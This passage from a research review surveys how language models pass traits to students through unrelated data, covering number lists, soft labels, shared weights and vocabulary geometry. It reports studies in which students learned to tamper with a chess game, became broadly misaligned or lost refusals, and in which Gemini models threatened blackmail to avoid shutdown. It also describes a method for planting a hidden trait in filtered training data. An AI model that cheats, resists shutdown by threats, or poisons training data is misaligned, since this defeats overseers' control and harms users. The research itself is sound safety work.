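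With prompted teachers, transfer again depended on the amount of data. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps with plain gradient descent. A student trained on 100,000 different lists acquired the preference for cats, but one trained 30 times on the same 10,000 lists did not. Training with Adam did transfer the preference from the repeated lists, so Adam does seem to transfer more from a small dataset.

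Tang and colleagues trained every weight of Pythia-160M by plain gradient descent, without LoRA or Adam. They again used a much higher learning rate than Adam needs, and the students still acquired the preference. Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to the conditions of the one-step theorem, because the teachers' weights had changed and training could change all of the students' weights. But the model is small, and the students were trained for many steps rather than one.

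| Study | Teacher | Number lists | Full fine-tuning | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | No transfer | Transfer, with LoRA |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer, with LoRA |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer, with LoRA |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 to 1 million | Transfer with 500,000 lists | Transfer with 100,000 lists, with LoRA |
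| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer, with full fine-tuning |

Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent transferred preferences from 10,000 lists about as well as Adam did, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings.

### When does rescaling preserve the guarantee?

The one-step theorem assumes plain gradient steps. Suppose instead that each model multiplies its gradient by a fixed matrix, $C_T$ for the teacher and $C_S$ for the student. For example, if every weight has its own learning rate, the matrix has those rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Assume both matrices are symmetric and never turn a vector by more than 90 degrees.

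Let the teacher take one small step on the trait loss, whose gradient is $g$. Its displacement is $D = -\eta_T\, C_T\, g$. The student's first step toward the teacher's outputs is then

$$s = \eta\; C_S\;\text{avg}_x\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, D,$$

and to first order its trait loss changes by

$$g \cdot s = -\eta\,\eta_T\;\text{avg}_x\,\big(J(x)\,C_S\,g\big)\cdot\big(J(x)\,C_T\,g\big).$$

If both models use the same table $C$, the right-hand side becomes $-\eta\,\eta_T\,\text{avg}_x\,|J(x)\,C\,g|^2$, which can't be positive, so the student's trait loss falls or stays level, as with plain gradient descent. The guarantee about weights can still fail, because the student may step away from the teacher's weights, as measured by the ordinary inner product, even while its trait loss falls. If the tables differ, the expression is an average of products of two different vectors, and it can have either sign.

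Both cases can occur in a model with two weights. Suppose its preference for cats is twice the first weight minus the second, and its score for 7 is the sum of the two weights.

- With plain gradient descent in both models, the teacher moves by $(2, -1)$ and its score rises by 1. The student moves by $(1, 1)$, and its liking for cats rises by 1.
- If both models train the second weight at four times the rate, the teacher moves by $(2, -4)$ and its score falls by 2. The student moves by $(-2, -8)$, and its liking rises by 4.
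- If only the student uses the higher rate, the teacher's score rises by 1 as before. The student moves by $(1, 4)$, and its liking *falls* by 2.

Restricting the student to an adapter is an extreme form of rescaling, in which some directions have a learning rate of zero. If the student in this example can train only its second weight, it moves by $(0, 1)$ and its liking falls by 1. If the teacher has the same restriction, both models move by $(0, -1)$ and the student's liking rises by 1.

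For LoRA's first plain gradient step, the formula for $\Delta W$ shows that the rescaling is multiplication by $A^\top A$, so the guarantee still holds if the teacher's and student's adapters start from the same random $A$. If the adapters are drawn separately, or the teacher trained all its weights, an individual student can move away from the trait. But $A^\top A$ averages to a multiple of the identity, which scales every direction equally, so the average student update over many random adapters is still toward the trait.

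The spread around that average is relatively larger at low ranks, so low-rank students should be less reliable by this argument. Feng and colleagues found the opposite over full training runs. Low rank probably helps because of how students fit noisy data over many steps, which a one-step calculation leaves out.

The guarantee generally doesn't cover Adam either. Adam computes its scales from each model's own gradients, so a teacher trained on questions about animals and a student trained on numbers will usually have different scales. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompted teachers, whose weights never changed. In the experiments, transfer is still common in both situations.

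### After the teacher's data end

Adam also affects transfer because each step follows a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, so data can keep influencing the weights after the student stops training on them. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested this in Qwen2.5-0.5B. One student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and a control student trained on ordinary numbers. Both then continued training on data without the teacher's signal.

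At the switch, Xu copied only the first moment from the owl student's training run into the control's. This did not immediately change the control's weights or outputs, but both diverged from their original course as training continued. Copying both the weights and the first moment reproduced nearly all of the owl student's later difference in behaviour.

At Adam's usual setting, a gradient's share of the running average shrinks by a tenth with every step, so less than a tenth of that share remains after 24 steps. Plain gradient descent keeps no running average and applies each change directly to the weights, and the experiments above show that it can still transfer traits. Transfer therefore does not depend on Adam's running average, though the average can delay part of the effect.

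Xu's results on later training matter more, because they show that ordinary training afterwards can reverse the effect of the teacher's data. For each of seven random seeds, the students trained for only eight more steps on each of six random selections of ordinary data. In 29 of the 42 cases, the earlier owl data left the student more inclined toward owls than its control, and in 13 cases less. A first-order calculation predicted the direction correctly every time, but it required both the later training data and the student's state at the switch to that data.

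## Must the student start from the teacher's weights?

Nearly all the language-model students studied so far, whatever their optimiser or adapter, started from the same weights as their teacher. Giving the student different starting weights makes transfer through number lists weaker and less reliable, but doesn't rule it out. The student needs to share some of the teacher's links between the imitated outputs and the trait, and two models can have similar links without sharing weights.

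The belief that the student and teacher must start from the same weights came from failed experiments. Tang and colleagues recount that Cloud and colleagues tried to pass traits between independently initialised models and got negative results. The one-step theorem gave a reason to expect this.

Blank and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and in each model they built steering vectors for ten traits, four of them animal preferences and six of them emotions. They then added each model's own vector to its activations and measured how well it predicted text that either model had written under the matching instruction. If $L_0$ is the loss without the vector and $L_v$ the loss with it, their score is

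$$\frac{L_0 - L_v}{L_0},$$

which is positive when the vector helps. A model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own number lists. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Between two versions of OLMo, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length, the vectors helped in every combination.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Blank and colleagues didn't train any students across the two model families. OLMo's vectors also had no effect on its predictions of ordinary Qwen text that openly displayed the traits. A student could presumably learn a trait from such text, so a vector's failure to predict a dataset doesn't show that a student would learn nothing from it. A full-strength vector can also overshoot, raising the loss where a smaller shift in the same direction would lower it.

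### Changing one thing at a time

Tang and colleagues trained students and controlled what each one had in common with its teacher. In some pairs of Pythia-160M models, both models began pretraining (the long initial training on general text) from the same random weights but trained on the text in different orders. In other pairs, both the random weights and the order differed. The published models that were supposed to differ only in their random weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained two new ones.

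They also used OLMo models pretrained on three different collections of text. Other pairs combined Pythia-160M with the larger Pythia-410M or with OLMo, which has a different architecture.

The one-step theorem assumes that teacher and student have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, so it applies only when both start from the same pretrained model. Two models that had the same random weights before pretraining have different weights after it, so the theorem does not cover them.

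For each pair of models, the researchers usually made ten teachers and trained students on their number lists with 30 to 56 combinations of training settings. Each combination also had a control student. They then counted exceedances, which are students that give the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than *any* control for that pair of models. If the controls range from 0.5% to 2%, a student at 1.9% doesn't count, even if its own control is at 0.5%. Counting exceedances can detect transfer that happens under only a few settings, which an average over all the runs might hide.

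| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
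| OLMo, same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every condition, far more students beat every control than chance would produce. When both the random weights and the data order differed in Pythia, 5,010 of 26,879 students did so. Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by repeatedly reassigning the control label at random, and the count rose above 586 in only 5% of the reassignments. So a shared start isn't strictly necessary, even when the data are number lists.

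But most students with different weights learned little. In that same condition, 81% failed to beat the best control, and the median gain of 0.8 points includes only those that beat it. Such a gain can still be large in relative terms, because the original 160M models gave the animals in these tests probabilities of only 0.11% to 1.24%.

The pooled medians also mix animals in different proportions. For dogs alone, the median gain among exceedances was 3.3 points when the models shared only their data order and 5.6 points when they shared neither data order nor starting weights. The pooled medians in the table rank these two conditions the other way. Tests that matched the animals and training settings found no significant difference in average gain between them.

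In Pythia, sharing the original random weights raised the average gain for dogs by 6.8 points compared with sharing nothing. In OLMo, it made no detectable difference. However, OLMo students that started from the same pretrained model as their teacher gained 8 to 9 points more on average than students in the other OLMo conditions. This suggests that the weights at the start of fine-tuning matter much more than those at the start of pretraining, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

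Transfer between different models also took longer. Same-model Pythia students reached their strongest preference after 3 to 10 passes through the lists, while the average preference of cross-model students was still rising after 20. In 70 of 72 comparisons that held the teacher's lists fixed, the same-model student had the stronger preference throughout. In the other two, its preference faded and became weaker than that of a cross-model student.

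The effect is slow and uneven, so an experiment with one training recipe and a few passes could easily miss it. This may explain some of the early failures. But training for 20 passes damaged the Pythia students' general language ability, so ordinary distillation would probably transfer less than the table suggests. The training did little damage to the OLMo students.

### Good teachers aren't always good students

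Swapping which model is the teacher and which is the student can greatly change how much transfers. A preference for dogs transferred strongly from a retrained copy of Pythia-160M to the original, but only weakly in the other direction. The differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs, so how well a model works as teacher or student depends partly on the trait.

To separate a snapshot's effect as a teacher from its effect as a student, Tang and colleagues made teachers from 13 snapshots of a model taken during pretraining, and trained students from all 13 on each teacher's lists. Transfer was roughly the product of two numbers, one for the teacher's snapshot and one for the student's, with a correction for snapshots close together in time. When they fitted this formula to part of the data, it explained 90% to 97% of the variation in the rest across the Pythia models they tested.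 The snapshot of Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps, for example, worked better as a teacher than as a student.

The strength of the teacher's own preference doesn't explain this pattern. Teachers made from early snapshots already had a near-perfect preference for the animal, but transfer between copies of those snapshots was weak. Transfer rose sharply only with snapshots from later in pretraining.

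The first-order theory doesn't predict the asymmetry either. Its formula for models with separate weights treats the two models' cross-task kernels alike, so swapping teacher and student should change little if the trait's gradient is similar in both. The asymmetry must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps how far each model's weights have to move to acquire the preference.

### Soft labels work across models

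With soft labels, the advantage of sharing weights disappeared. Tang and colleagues distilled preferences for bears and lions between ten versions of Pythia-160M, in all 100 combinations of teacher and student. They also tested four other animals on fewer pairs. Every student acquired more of the preference than its control, and same-model pairs did no better than the others.

They then tested whether the preference for bears transferred between models of different sizes, from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and between some model families. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own original model. The four failures all had Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher with at least a billion weights. As a teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model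 in the test.

The likely reason is that soft labels can show the trait directly, and a student can learn from that whatever weights it starts from. When the animal names were excluded from the loss, almost none of the trait passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, though some of it still passed between copies of the same model. This fits the idea that shared weights matter most for the part of the signal that doesn't show the trait, but the comparison covers only one animal and one pair of different models.

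### Similar vocabularies

Removing a word from the labels doesn't always stop a student from learning to prefer it. Madl trained teachers to favour a single word, then trained students on the teachers' soft labels with that word left out of the loss. When the word was the name of a commercial entity, the students' average probability of giving it rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value.

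The explanation lies in the vocabulary layer, where words with related meanings often have similar rows of weights. Suppose a model has two final activations and these rows:

- "six": $(1, 0.2)$
- "eight": $(1, -0.2)$
- "seven": $(1, 0)$

Training has raised the teacher's scores for all three words by 1, but the student is trained only on the scores for "six" and "eight". To match both, it must shift its activations by $(1, 0)$, which also raises its score for "seven" by 1.

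A student with different weights would do the same if its words were related in the same way. If its rows are $(0, 2)$ for "six", $(1, 1)$ for "eight" and $(0.5, 1.5)$ for "seven", it has to shift its activations by $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its score for "seven" again rises by 1. The two models share no weights in these rows, but in both, "seven" lies exactly halfway between "six" and "eight". Models trained on similar text tend to learn similar relations between words, and Madl calls the resulting vocabulary geometry convergent.

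Madl tested this explanation in Pythia-410M by also removing the word's closest neighbours from the loss. The missing word's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33 when the nearest 5 neighbours were removed, to 0.21 with 20 removed and to 0.03 with 100 removed. Removing the same number of random words of similar frequency had no effect, though this was a single run. In another test, Madl edited the word's row so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours' rows. The probability fell below 0.001, but the model could still learn the word from labels that included it.

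The students in these tests were copies of their teachers' original models, so the 0.40 alone doesn't show that a student with different weights would learn the same thing. Madl reports, however, that this route doesn't depend on a shared initialization. Other models could also use the hint in the labels, since a teacher's preference for "six" and "eight" provides some information about "seven".

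If similar vocabularies make a shared start unnecessary, then a shared start should be necessary again once that similarity is removed. When Madl moved a trait from the vocabulary to a random output layer, transfer again depended on the shared start. Madl describes this as only directional support, with transfer close to its minimum. The finding agrees with the results from digit classifiers, where the students needed the teacher's random digit output layer.

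The vocabulary route probably explains only a little of what students pick up from number lists. Madl gave teachers a favourite digit, had them write number sequences, and left that digit out of the students' loss. The digit's probability still rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and editing the digit's row eliminated the effect. Madl doesn't claim that this is the main route for preferences. The route should matter even less for animals, because their names are much less closely related to numbers than digits are to each other.

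### Log-linearity

A second explanation for transfer between different models doesn't refer to their weights at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, treat a language model as a table of probabilities. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's request and $r$ a response. The model is log-linear if it is possible to represent $s$ by a vector $\phi(s)$ and the pair $(p, r)$ by a vector $\psi(p,r)$ such that

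$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p, r)$$

for all system prompts, requests and responses. The vectors need about 10,000 entries each, which is very few considering how many possible texts they have to describe. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, cites measurements showing that the error shrinks steadily as the vectors get longer. The pattern is absent in untrained models and emerges during pretraining.

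If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, an instruction $s$ changes the log-probability of a response by

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx v_s \cdot \psi(p, r), \qquad v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing).$$

Averaged over responses that a teacher writes under the instruction, the left-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. An owl-loving teacher's number lists must therefore have, on average, a positive or zero component along $v_s$.

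Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on Shetty's lecture, state two further assumptions that connect this to fine-tuning: that fine-tuning mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves $\psi$ almost unchanged, and that training on many responses pushes $\phi(\varnothing)$ toward the sum of their vectors. If that sum points partly along $v_s$, the student starts to behave as though it had received the instruction. The push from each example can be tiny, as long as the pushes add up.

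The second assumption is that $\psi$ is about the same in different models, so data push different models in similar ways. The instruction must also move both models in a similar direction, which is plausible for an instruction such as "respond in Spanish". Earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty gives some support for a shared $\psi$. They found that the linear relations between prompts were consistent across language models, even when measured on nonsensical continuations.

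Aden-Ali and colleagues used this theory to put a trait into data that no teacher with the trait had written.

1. They start with an existing preference dataset, in which each request has one answer marked as better and one marked as worse.
2. A selecting model, OLMo2-7B-Instruct, computes how much an instruction increases its relative preference for the better answer.
3. They remove examples directly related to the trait. For an animal, that means every mention of it, and for a foreign language, everything that isn't in English.
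4. They keep the highest-scoring tenth and train a student to favour the better answers, without giving it the instruction.

The main result is that this selection can change the behaviour of students, including those from other model families. Depending on the instruction, students replied in Spanish, answered like a despot or brought up a chosen animal. For example, one student warned of an elephant in the bushes when asked for budgeting advice.

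The theory proves less than the experiments suggest. In Shetty's informal statement, the theorem guarantees that training changes the student's preferences between answers in a way that correlates with the instruction's effect, provided the selecting model is close to the student's starting model. It doesn't cover selecting with one model family and training another, so the cross-family result depends on the assumption that $\psi$ is shared.

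The experiments also use selection rather than imitation of a teacher. Ordinary answers vary in tone, subject and wording, so a filter that removes direct mentions can leave many faint hints. The most favourable tenth of a large dataset may contain a great many. Number lists contain far fewer hints that different models could interpret in the same way.

Tang and colleagues report that Andrew Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between model families through filtered natural-language text. But Simon Schrodi and colleagues found only a few modest cases of transfer between different models when they used number sequences.

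### What has to match

A shared starting model helps but is not necessary. It helps a lot with number lists, because the links between numbers and animals seem to be largely accidents of a particular model's weights, as Hadley and Gultepe's experiment with noisy weights suggested. A copy of the teacher's original model has all the same links, while a separately trained model shares only some of them.

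Two models trained on similar text may learn the same associations, such as between "six" and "seven" or between a style of answer and a kind of speaker, even if they started from different weights. Choosing a student from another model family should therefore reduce accidental transfer through data like number lists, but it gives much less protection when the student learns from ordinary prose or from the teacher's full probabilities.

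## Which dispositions pass through unrelated data?

Most of the traits so far have been favourite animals, which a student can express in one word. In later experiments, teachers passed on skills, behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, and a general tendency to misbehave. The students almost always acquired less of the trait than their teachers had, and some of the more demanding traits passed only when students trained on soft labels or on far more data.

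### Neighbouring preferences

A student can acquire a preference similar to its teacher's rather than the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite cities, animals or colours, then measured how much the student's probability rose for all 30 answers in that category. They used five chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, several kinds of data besides number lists, and both hard and soft labels. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald".

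These gains are measured against the original model, not a control student, so they include some changes unrelated to the teacher. Qwen initially gave "blue" 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours. Early in training, "blue" became less likely in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours became more likely. But related answers still rose together in all 30 settings after the researchers subtracted the changes that the students shared.

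A preference can shift to related answers when it transfers. In one comparison that did use a control student, a student was trained on number lists from a teacher that preferred vermilion. Its probability of answering "red" was about 54,000 times the control's, and its probability of "scarlet" was about 500 times the control's, but "vermilion" was only 1.2 times as likely. A test that counted only "vermilion" would have found almost no transfer. In earlier experiments, some of the animal preferences that seemed not to transfer may also have raised the probability of a related answer that nobody counted.

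The steering-vector account fits these results well. When Zhao and Zhong added a teacher's vector to the original Qwen model, the resulting gains across all the answers correlated with the students' gains at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the setting. Measures based on entangled numbers predicted the students' gains much less well.

### From number lists to pictures

Amjith and colleagues tested whether a preference learned from numbers also affects pictures. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B students with hard labels on 100,000 number lists from prompted teachers. The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same model to process text prompts, so the researchers could substitute a student without changing the rest of the generator.

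The generator drew leopards 9.4 percentage points more often with a leopard student when asked for "A spotted animal." In a separate run that included control students, cat and owl students produced their animal more often than the controls did for all five random seeds, by an average of 8.3 points.

Colours and art styles rose by less than one point. The students had still acquired the colours, since their activations for unrelated images shifted toward the colour about as much as animal students' activations shifted toward the animal. But a student adds roughly the same vector at every word, and the generator takes the colour of a dress mainly from the word "dress". When the researchers concentrated the change for "crimson" on that word, the dress turned crimson, but spreading the change over the whole prompt had little effect. A student can therefore have a trait that does not show in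 a particular kind of output.

The topic again passed more reliably than the feeling about it. On prompts about a loved animal, students of cat-hating teachers also made the generator draw more cats, by 7.8 points versus 16.5 for students of cat-loving teachers. Some of the hatred may still have passed, since for 18 of 19 students of hating teachers, the change in weights matched the model's representation of a phrase such as "hate owl" better than its representation of "love owl".

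Some visual preferences pass less well than preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gains of only 1.33 to 3.50 points for preferences about faces, such as headwear, in Qwen2-VL-2B, and some of the confidence intervals include zero.

### Skills

A skill, unlike a preference, requires different answers to different questions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. The teacher then answered general instructions. The researchers removed any prompts and answers with words related to spelling or letter counting, which left 11,000 examples.

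A student trained on the remaining answers with hard labels counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the original model and 26.6% for a control student. When the researchers restricted LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between words, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

The same kind of data did not help a student built on a different model, Nemotron, which scored 9.5% against its control's 9.3%. This suggests that the answers contain no general information about how to count. But the failure could also be because Nemotron had almost no counting skill to strengthen, whereas Qwen already had some. The test had eleven equally common answers, so Nemotron would have scored 9.1% by always giving the same one.

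To see whether a steering vector could do as well, the researchers trained one directly on correctly answered counting questions. The best vector reached 48.8%, better than the first student but well below the second, even though the second student's training data contained no counting questions. On counts from 11 to 15, outside the teacher's training range, the second student scored 11.1% and the vector scored zero.

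So the better student must have learned more than this vector could express. This limits the steering account but doesn't refute it for simple preferences. The test added the vector at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, so a vector added more widely might have done better. Still, 48.8% is a large gain from adding a constant vector, which presumably makes the model use an ability it already has.

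A second task tested a skill the model could not already have. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly weighted neural network that turned four numbers into four others. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and general answers, using soft labels with digits and number words removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for the best linear formula.

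That result came from the best of three random networks. For the other two, the students explained 21% and 25% of the variation, slightly less than a linear formula did. With hard labels, the student explained none of the variation, although it learned to reply with four numbers, which the original model almost never did. A steering vector explained 39% on ordinary test inputs but only 11% on inputs halfway between whole numbers. The student explained 29% on those halfway inputs. The evidence that a wholly new skill can be passed on is therefore much weaker than the evidence that an existing one can get stronger.

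### Behaviour that depends on a condition

A more complicated trait, a behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, can also pass through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a question contained a female name, and in English otherwise. They then trained three students with soft labels on 90,000 number lists, which contained neither names nor French. When a question contained a female name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. They never answered in French otherwise. The rate varied widely among the students, from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students also responded to female names that their teachers had not been trained on.

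Hard labels also worked, with 50 times as many lists. That student's rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

A constant push can produce a conditional behaviour. Suppose a model switches to French when some internal signal exceeds 1, and a female name contributes 0.6 to that signal. A constant push of another 0.6 then changes the language only when the name is present. In the hard-label experiment, the teacher was the original model with a single added vector, so this result is compatible with the steering account, unlike the best letter-counting result.

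Madl studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. A model that says "yes" more often would look sycophantic, so Madl measured how much more agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. The teacher was a fine-tuned copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model. Its student learned from soft labels on replies to factual claims, but the loss excluded words that express agreement or correction.

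The student acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect, with little variation across three runs. Across two model families, and for the opposite habit of contradicting users, the share ranged from 0.49 to 0.69. The data were still somewhat related to the trait, because the prompts contained the kind of claims a sycophant responds to. The result shows that removing the obvious words from the labels does not prevent transfer, which is a weaker finding than transfer through number lists.

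Words with related meanings do not explain it either. When Madl left the closest neighbours of the agreement words out of the loss, the share fell only to 0.59, whereas the same step had nearly eliminated a preference for a single word. Madl also swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's inner layers kept the habit when combined with the original output layer, but the student's output layer had almost no effect when combined with the original inner layers.

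### Misbehaviour

Number lists can also pass on a tendency to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher to cheat in a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. They trained three students with soft labels on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. The difference is far too large to be chance, even though each student played only 64 games.

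Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied broader misalignment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B teachers on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. On a set of medical and sports questions, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems gave such answers 25.6% of the time with hard labels and 31.8% with soft labels.

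Those comparisons use the original model, not a control student. But training with a well-behaved teacher made misaligned students safer, even on similar data, so the rise is unlikely to be a side effect of training in general. Some of the rise also occurred when the students read only the reference answers from the mathematics dataset and the teacher supplied only probabilities; those students reached 21.8%.

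A smaller set of general requests passed on much more, 57.6% with hard labels and 71.5% with soft labels, even though a second model had filtered out harmful answers. These data are harder to call unrelated than mathematics data, because general requests give a teacher more freedom in how to respond and a filter may miss subtle signs of bad intent.

Morgulis and Hewitt, summarising earlier work, describe transferred misalignment as modest and diffuse, meaning that students become generally worse instead of acquiring a specific disposition. Askin and colleagues found larger effects with a recognisable pattern. With soft labels, a Qwen3-14B student misbehaved on the same kinds of request as its teacher, even when the training text came from a model with a different pattern of misbehaviour. The teachers' misalignment was also broad, so diffuse misalignment in a student may accurately reflect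 its teacher's.

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, do report damage beyond the teacher's trait. Students of a sycophantic GPT-2 teacher became sycophantic after training on about 250 number lists, and their truthfulness, helpfulness and reasoning scores also fell. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and a small sentence-comparison model scored each answer by its similarity to a reference. Similar wording can raise that score even when the answer disagrees with the reference.

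### What makes a trait easier to pass on?

A teacher that shows a trait more strongly usually passes on more of it. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of two chat models to different degrees, then used hard labels to train students on these teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless requests. As the teachers' refusals grew weaker, the share of the change that Qwen2.5-7B students acquired rose from 0.32 to 0.61. Llama-2-7B students barely changed until their teacher complied with nearly all harmful requests, and then acquired 0.25 to 0.32 of its change.

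König and colleagues see a sharp threshold in Llama, but some of that sharpness probably comes from measuring compliance in percentages. When a model rarely complies, its log-odds of complying, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, can rise considerably with little change in the percentage. In log-odds, the Llama student moved about 0.2 times as far as its teacher when the teacher complied 45% of the time and about 0.4 times as far when the teacher complied 94% of the time, which is still a rise but a much gentler one. They also did not test teachers steered in random directions, so general damage to the model could account for part of the effect.

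The table compares the larger experiments by the share of the teacher's change that reached the student, calculated where necessary from the published scores. The tests vary too much for small differences in this share to matter.

| Trait | Model | Training data | Labels | Compared with | Share acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | General answers | Hard | Control student, or original model for the higher figure | 0.25 to 0.48 |
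| Random network's outputs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Word lists and general answers | Soft | Always giving the average output | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| French after a female name | Qwen3.5-9B | Number lists | Soft | Questions without a female name | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma-3-1B | Replies to claims, agreement words left out | Soft | Original model | 0.63 |
| Cheating at chess | Qwen3.6-27B | Number lists | Soft | Original model | 0.53 |
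| Misalignment | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Hard | Original model | 0.25 |
| Misalignment | Llama-3.1-8B | Filtered general answers | Hard | Original model | 0.66 |
| Weakened refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | Answers to harmless requests | Hard | Control student | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Weakened refusals | Llama-2-7B | Answers to harmless requests | Hard | Control student | About 0 to 0.32 |

It also seems to help if the student can already do what the trait requires. Training on hard labels improved letter counting, which the original model could already do, though poorly. When the labels came from the random network, the student learned only the format of the answers. The chess students already cheated occasionally before training. The vermilion student's shift toward red may be a similar case, in which a weak signal strengthened a more familiar answer. No experiment has varied familiarity while keeping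 everything else the same, so the evidence is only a pattern across studies.

More complex dispositions seem harder to transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt tried to pass on eight whole sentences, such as "AI is superior to humans", through 10,000 number lists with hard labels. Prompted teachers failed to transfer the sentences. Steered teachers made them more probable in all four models tested, but the probabilities stayed low.

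However, a trait that is complicated to describe may be simple for a model to learn. Misalignment covers many kinds of bad answer, yet it passed at least as well as the rule about French. Askin and colleagues cite evidence that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily toward general misbehaviour than toward misbehaviour on one subject, so the broader trait may be simpler to learn.

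## What is copied when the data do show the teacher's behaviour?

Developers usually train students on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions, and rarely on lists of numbers. Those answers can show signs of the teacher's dispositions in their tone or assumptions.

Student models pick up traits from teachers in other model families by training on their outputs, often even after researchers delete every example that openly shows the trait. Researchers mostly don't know what in the remaining text carries the trait.

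### Traits that Gemini models pass on

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. If the examples are the source, deleting the bad ones ought to help. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update of June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues investigate why it often doesn't. They study three traits:

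- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
- **Blackmail:** in a contrived test, the model threatens to reveal someone's affair to avoid being shut down.

The student was always the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and trained students on different sets of answers to them. One set was the answers used to train Olmo, which came from two other models. The rest came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the prompts were the same, differences between these students had to come from the answers.

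The choice of teacher strongly affected date confusion and blackmail. Both traits persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the student trained on Olmo's. In general, teachers with more of a trait produced students with more of it. The choice of teacher hardly affected negative emotion, however, which fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning data.

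The students, though, were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more often. Engels and colleagues think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles. If so, a student might inherit that inclination without whatever restrains its teacher.

Google DeepMind also takes these results as evidence that subliminal learning isn't the explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Subliminal learning can occur between models with different starting weights, but the transfer was mostly small in Tang and colleagues' tests, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the whole effect here.

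### Deleting examples and replacing them

To find out which answers mattered, the researchers picked out prompts where the answer from Gemini or from Olmo's data contained a date (734 of the 10,000 cases) or role-play (540). They then changed only the answers to those prompts. The results had the same pattern for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the student have the trait? |
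|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
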